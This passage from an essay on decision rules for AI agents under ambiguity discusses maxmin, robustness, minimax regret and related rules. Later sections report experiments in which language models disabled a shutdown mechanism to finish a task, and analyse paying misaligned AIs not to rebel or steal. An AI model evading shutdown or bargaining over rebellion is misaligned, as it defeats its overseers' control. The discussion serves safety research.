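Bayesians also object that the line between ambiguity and ordinary uncertainty is arbitrary, because both are just ignorance. Suppose an agent hasn't had time to work out whether some large number is prime. The answer is already fixed, so the agent might reason that the probability is either 0 or 1 and allow for every value in between. It would then refuse to stake 1 unit to win a billion on either "prime" or "not prime". If both bets were on offer, it could accept a coin toss between them, which gives an even chance of winning whichever answer is right, but it would still refuse either bet offered alone.

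In a learning problem, at least, the line between ambiguity and chance isn't arbitrary, because more data reduces disagreement between models but not chance. This supports representing ambiguity, but assuming the worst about it needs a further argument. The prime-number example is mostly a reason not to admit a range of 0 to 1 too readily, since an agent that knows roughly how common primes are has evidence for a narrower range.

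### Priors that nothing supports

The best-known defence of departing from expected utility starts from the fact that a single prior assigns an exact probability to every event, even when there is no evidence for one. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, when you don't know what either word means. Treating "all are" and "not all are" as equally likely gives one half. Treating the four possible relations between the classes as equally likely (either contains the other, they don't overlap, or they are logically independent) gives a different answer. Any probability you pick is coherent, but you have no evidence for choosing it over another.

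The main premise of Gilboa and colleagues is that rational beliefs must be supported by evidence as well as consistent with each other. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can keep that belief forever without violating any of Savage's axioms, because no data can raise a probability of zero. They compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a person can follow while treating everyone badly.

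Gilboa and colleagues consider a health official who must decide whether babies should get a new vaccine. It will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They argue that it would be irrational for the official, who may have to face bereaved parents, to make up a prior and act on it. The official could instead keep to standard practice or plan for the worst case, but the first favours the status quo and the second violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational, and that the sensible question is which choice is the most rational.

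They also question how much Savage's theorem can require of an agent. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank every conceivable act, and each state specifies how every option would turn out. With Ellsberg's two urns, the agent chooses among only four bets, but it must rank sixteen conceivable acts over the four combinations of colours. It draws from only one urn, so it never finds out which combination was true. A learning agent that sees only the result of the action it took is in the same position.

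The strongest reply is that someone also has to choose the set of priors. In the three-option example, maxmin defers if $p$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and takes Familiar if $p$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the evidence may not favour either range. A Bayesian can also say that acting on 0.5 doesn't mean claiming to know that 0.5 is right.

Gilboa and colleagues seem to show that coherence isn't enough for rationality. Their argument gives maxmin only modest support, though it gives more when a public procedure determines the set of priors. If a company uses a confidence region with a stated error rate as that set, outsiders can at least check the procedure's assumptions and how often it fails in tests.

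### Robustness instead of aversion

Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that ambiguity aversion isn't the rational response to ambiguity, but he thinks a rational response exists, which he calls robustness. A robust choice avoids arbitrariness and takes proper account of every reasonable prior.

His main example is a version of Pascal's wager with $m$ rival gods:

| | God $i$ exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
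|---|---|---|---|
| Follow faith $i$ | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Following faith $i$ is better than a secular life only if god $i$ has a probability above 5 per cent. If there are more than 20 faiths and there is no evidence favouring one over another, they can't all have a probability that high. Picking a faith at random yields $-11 + 20/m$ if some god exists, which is worse than −10, and −1 if none does, which is worse than 0. So anyone who picks a particular faith must be favouring it for no reason, and Nehring concludes that the secular life is the robust choice. An α-maxmin agent that weights the best and worst cases equally would still pick a faith, because it scores each faith at −1 and the secular life at −5.

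Robust choices can depend on the menu of options. Suppose there are three states and the agent knows nothing about which is true. One menu contains a sure payoff of 0 and three bets that pay $(3,-2,-2)$, $(-2,3,-2)$ and $(-2,-2,3)$. Nothing distinguishes the bets, and picking one at random has an expected payoff of −1/3 in every state, so the robust choice is 0.

Another menu contains the certain 0, the bet $(3,-2,-2)$ and a third option that pays $(5,-5,-5)$. Subtracting $(3,-2,-2)$ from each option gives $(-3,2,2)$, $(0,0,0)$ and $(2,-3,-3)$. Each option pays the same in states 2 and 3, so these states can count as one. The first and third options are then mirror images, and a coin toss between them yields −1/2 on average in every state, so the second option is best. After $(3,-2,-2)$ is added back, this means that the agent should take the bet, which it rejected in favour of 0 from the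 other menu.

Minimax regret makes the same two choices, so Nehring's argument also defends the menu-dependence for which Chernoff condemned that rule. Nehring thinks the agent's judgements about which outcomes are better should never depend on the menu. But when those judgements don't settle the choice, the agent can still ask which available alternative has the best support, and the answer depends on what the other alternatives are. If choices must never depend on the menu either, Nehring's other requirements lead to maxmin, which he calls "semi-rational".

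He also rejects Gajdos and colleagues' method of shrinking a set of priors towards its centre, because the centre depends on how someone describes the problem. With two models and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the range of $p$ is 0.3 to 0.7 and the agent takes Familiar. If the designer lists model 2 as two identical models, the centre moves to $p = 1/3$, the range becomes 0.2 to 0.6, and the agent defers. A designer can avoid this by choosing a base prior that divides model 2's weight between the copies, but then needs some basis for choosing that prior.

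Nehring's own rule rescales expected utilities so that, under each extreme prior, the best admissible option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then maximises the lowest score across those priors. In the three-option example with every $p$ admissible, an agent following the rule chooses Familiar about 76 per cent of the time and Novel the rest.

The rescaling ignores the size of the stakes. Suppose one option pays 1 under model 1 and −1,000 under model 2, and the alternative always pays 0. Under the rule, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Nehring would answer that anyone who finds the stakes decisive should express that by ruling out priors that give model 2 a probability below about one in a thousand. He expects his rule to prove too simple, and few designers would trust an agent that flips a coin here.

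### Choosing for someone else

We can treat a person's dislike of unknown odds as a taste that needs no further justification. But a designer chooses a program's attitude to unknown odds, and so needs a reason for the choice. The need for justification is also greater because the designer, like the health official, is risking other people's lives or money.

The explanation of ambiguity aversion as a misplaced habit helps identify when an agent has reason to be cautious. An agent that reads messages from strangers may face people who know more than it does and want to exploit it, while an agent that controls a furnace has no such opponent. An ambiguity-neutral agent can account for this difference by treating an offer as evidence. Suppose half the people who might offer you a bet on heads have already seen a fair coin land and offer only if it landed tails, while the rest haven't looked and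 always offer. Then the probability of heads, given an offer, is one third.

The agent and its designers may also disagree about how uncertain the situation is. The agent often knows more about the particular case, while the designers know more about how such agents go wrong. Suppose the agent estimates $p$ at 0.9, but its designers give that estimate only half weight by using contamination with ε = 0.5. The lowest value of $p$ is then 0.45, so the agent chooses Familiar instead of Novel.

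Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the mathematician Émile Borel, who defined an event's probability as the one the best-informed people agree on. On that view, if an agent's designers could settle a question, the agent should ask them before it assumes the worst. If nobody can settle it, the agent shouldn't let its own confidence override its designers' doubts about how it formed that confidence.

A similar question is whose attitude the agent should have. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, treats alignment as a relationship among an AI, its user, its developer and society. The paper is about attitudes to risk, but the same choices arise for ambiguity. It contrasts thinking of an agent as a proxy for its user with thinking of it as an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy would presumably need to share the user's attitude,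 whereas a tool could come with a fixed attitude that users know about in advance. Developers also have a stake, because a reckless agent exposes them to legal and moral liability. The paper also considers how an agent could learn a user's attitude through imitation, prompting or a model of the user's preferences, and argues that some ways of eliciting the attitude are much more reliable than others.

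Society has a stake in how agents handle ambiguity that it does not have with ordinary risk. Suppose a million copies of an agent take Novel, and model 1 has a probability of 0.6. If a separate random draw decides which model applies to each copy, the average payoff will be almost exactly 60. If one unknown model applies to all of them, the average will be either 100 or 0. Each user faces the same odds either way, but in the second case everyone can fail at once. So it seems reasonable to let users choose an attitude to ambiguity within limits that developers or governments set, with tighter limits where copies share an untested assumption.

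### A neutral agent with heavier penalties

An ambiguity-neutral agent with a suitable utility function can show much of this caution. Suppose that universal failure does society extra damage worth 50 units per copy. Novel is then worth −50 under model 2, and a neutral agent with $p = 0.6$ chooses Familiar because its expected value is 56, compared with 40 for Novel. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent gets its caution in a similar way, from a prior that allows for very low rewards. Such agents keep to their plans and explore when exploring is worth the risk.

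An ambiguity-neutral agent can't treat known and unknown probabilities differently when the stakes are the same. Suppose two actions each gain 1 unit if they work and lose $L$ units if they fail. For the first, the chance of failure is known from long experience to be 1 per cent. For the second, it could be anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent, and the agent's prior averages 1 per cent. A neutral agent accepts both actions if $L$ is 50 and refuses both if $L$ is 100. A maxmin agent accepts the first and refuses the second if $L$ is 50.

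A Bayesian would say that the neutral agent is right to treat the two alike, unless something else distinguishes them, such as many copies failing together. In that case the designer can put the difference into the utility function. This reply is strong and probably covers most cases in which people want an AI agent to be ambiguity-averse. It doesn't help if the average of 1 per cent is itself a guess. The agent multiplies any penalty in its utility function by the probability of disaster, so if the prior makes that probability a thousand times too low, the penalty has to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect.

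### Agents that stay uncertain about what people want

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants. It can act, do nothing, or defer to the user, who lets it go ahead or switches it off. The assistant learns about the user's utility function from the user's expressed preferences. Benavoli et al. prove that if the user is rational, the assistant always stays under supervision. If the user sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the user's utility.

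Suppose an assistant is considering an action that is worth 10 to the user with probability $q$ and −10 otherwise. It can act, do nothing, or defer to the user, who makes the wrong call 10 per cent of the time. The expected value is $20q - 10$ for acting, $10q - 1$ for deferring and 0 for doing nothing, so the assistant defers if $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. An assistant that works with a single best guess in effect sets $q$ to 0 or 1, so it never defers.

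The assistant in this example is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The result therefore supports uncertainty about what people want, but gives no particular support to maxmin or any other form of ambiguity aversion.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, in this case the user's. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare them. Someone forced to choose may choose differently on different days, and the assistant will treat this as irrationality. In the example above, if the assistant concludes that the user is wrong half the time, deferring is never its best option. The remedy is to let people report that they can't compare two answers, and to use a model of preferences that allows for such reports.

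The last proposal from Benavoli and colleagues is an absolute constraint. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Under expected utility, a valuable enough task can always outweigh an instruction to shut down. They give the instruction lexical priority, meaning that no amount of success at the task can compensate for evading it. This abandons the Archimedean property, which is closely related to the continuity axiom.

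The constraint needs careful wording. An agent that puts minimising the chance of accidentally blocking a shutdown above everything else would ruin a task to lower that chance by one in a billion. The designer could apply the priority only to deliberate evasion after someone gives the shutdown instruction, or could have the agent ignore tiny differences in probability. The second option requires a threshold, and the agent may not know whether a difference is above or below it, so the problem of unknown probabilities returns.

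### Agents that are risk-averse about resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends a different kind of caution, in which an AI values each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. This is meant to protect against AIs whose goals turn out to be wrong. Such an AI might have little to lose by rebelling, so people could pay it to cooperate, and a risk-averse AI would accept a far smaller payment than a risk-neutral one.

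The suggested utility function for wealth $w$, in dollars, is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the degree of risk aversion. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, rebellion gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of enormous wealth and otherwise nothing, and the AI thinks people are 51 per cent likely to keep a promise to pay. Since utility can't exceed 1, the expected utility of rebellion is at most 0.5. An offer of about $394 has a slightly higher expected utility. Forethought calculates that this comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. If $\alpha$ is 10,000 times smaller, the AI is almost risk-neutral about sums of around $1,000, and the offer has to be about $3.94 million.

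An AI that is too risk-averse may also choose to steal. With this formula, an AI with $\alpha$ above about 0.07 prefers a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. No offer works if the AI is more confident that it can rebel successfully than that people will pay, so Forethought expects the proposal to be most useful before AIs become extremely powerful.

All of this relies on the AI's own probabilities, so an AI can be risk-averse in this sense and neutral about ambiguity. Adding ambiguity aversion could make the AI more or less willing to cooperate. If the AI's estimate of its chance of succeeding in a rebellion ranges from 30 to 70 per cent and the chance of payment is a known 51 per cent, a maxmin AI will cooperate for about $89. But if the rebellion has a known 50 per cent chance of success and the chance of payment ranges from 30 to 70 per cent, no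 payment is enough. Ambiguity aversion favours whichever option the AI understands better, so people who wanted to rely on ambiguity aversion would need a long record of keeping their promises.

### Five rules on five tests

The table compares the main rules. In it, maxmin and minimax regret use all the models the agent hasn't ruled out, and ε-contamination means maxmin over a contaminated base prior.

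| Rule | Avoids dominated plans | Consistent over time | Caution fades with evidence | Ignores irrelevant options | Protects against a wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Maxmin | If it compares whole plans, except in ties | In special cases or with commitment | Only if it drops models | Yes | Strongly |
| Minimax regret | If it compares whole plans, except in ties | In special cases or with commitment | Only if it drops models | No | Strongly, in terms of regret |
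| ε-contamination | If it compares whole plans | In special cases or with commitment | Usually, but surprises increase it | Yes | Partly |
| Smooth ambiguity | If it compares whole plans | In special cases or with commitment | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The entries for dominated plans assume that the neutral, smooth and contaminated rules give every model some weight, which rules out bad choices in ties. Every rule except the neutral one can lead to bad choices if the agent judges each step separately.

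Maxmin and ε-contamination are consistent when their sets of priors are rectangular, and smooth ambiguity is consistent under a similar condition. Minimax regret can also lead an agent to reverse its plan. In the urn with a hint, suppose a correct bet on black pays 1.1 and a correct bet on red pays 1. Before the hint, the largest regret is 0.33 for black and 0.4 for red, so the agent plans to bet on black. If it updates every prior after the hint "not yellow", the largest regret becomes 1 for black and stays at 0.4 for red, so it switches to red.

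*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains that evidence usually brings the probabilities in a set closer together. But an agent that admits every prior stays cautious unless it drops models that fit the evidence badly, and whatever rule an agent uses, its caution doesn't fade on questions its data can't answer.

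Only minimax regret changes its ranking of two options when someone adds a third, though on Nehring's view this can be legitimate.

The last column assumes that the three-option agent starts with $p = 0.85$ and that model 2 is true. The neutral agent and the square-root version of smooth ambiguity choose Novel and get 0. The contaminated rule with ε = 0.4 and minimax regret without randomising both choose Familiar and get 35, while maxmin defers and gets 45. If model 1 is true, the order reverses. The neutral and smooth agents get 100, the contaminated rule and minimax regret get 70, and maxmin gets 45. A more sharply curved smooth rule would also have avoided Novel, but none of the rules protects against a model that isn't on the list.

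The neutral rule suits an agent that can explore safely, recover from mistakes and rely on its prior, such as one that recommends articles. Maxmin is easier to defend when an agent trains once on a log that covers a good policy, someone needs a guaranteed minimum, and deferring does little harm. Minimax regret suits an agent that has a fixed menu of options and overseers who will compare the result with what was achievable. It also works well for choosing training situations in a simulator.

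ε-contamination suits a designer who mostly trusts a base prior and can say roughly how much. Smooth ambiguity is better when the scale of rewards is fixed and the designer wants to set beliefs and caution separately. A hospital's treatment program might reasonably use maxmin to choose its first policy from old records and a more neutral rule later, once doctors can monitor its results and reverse its mistakes.
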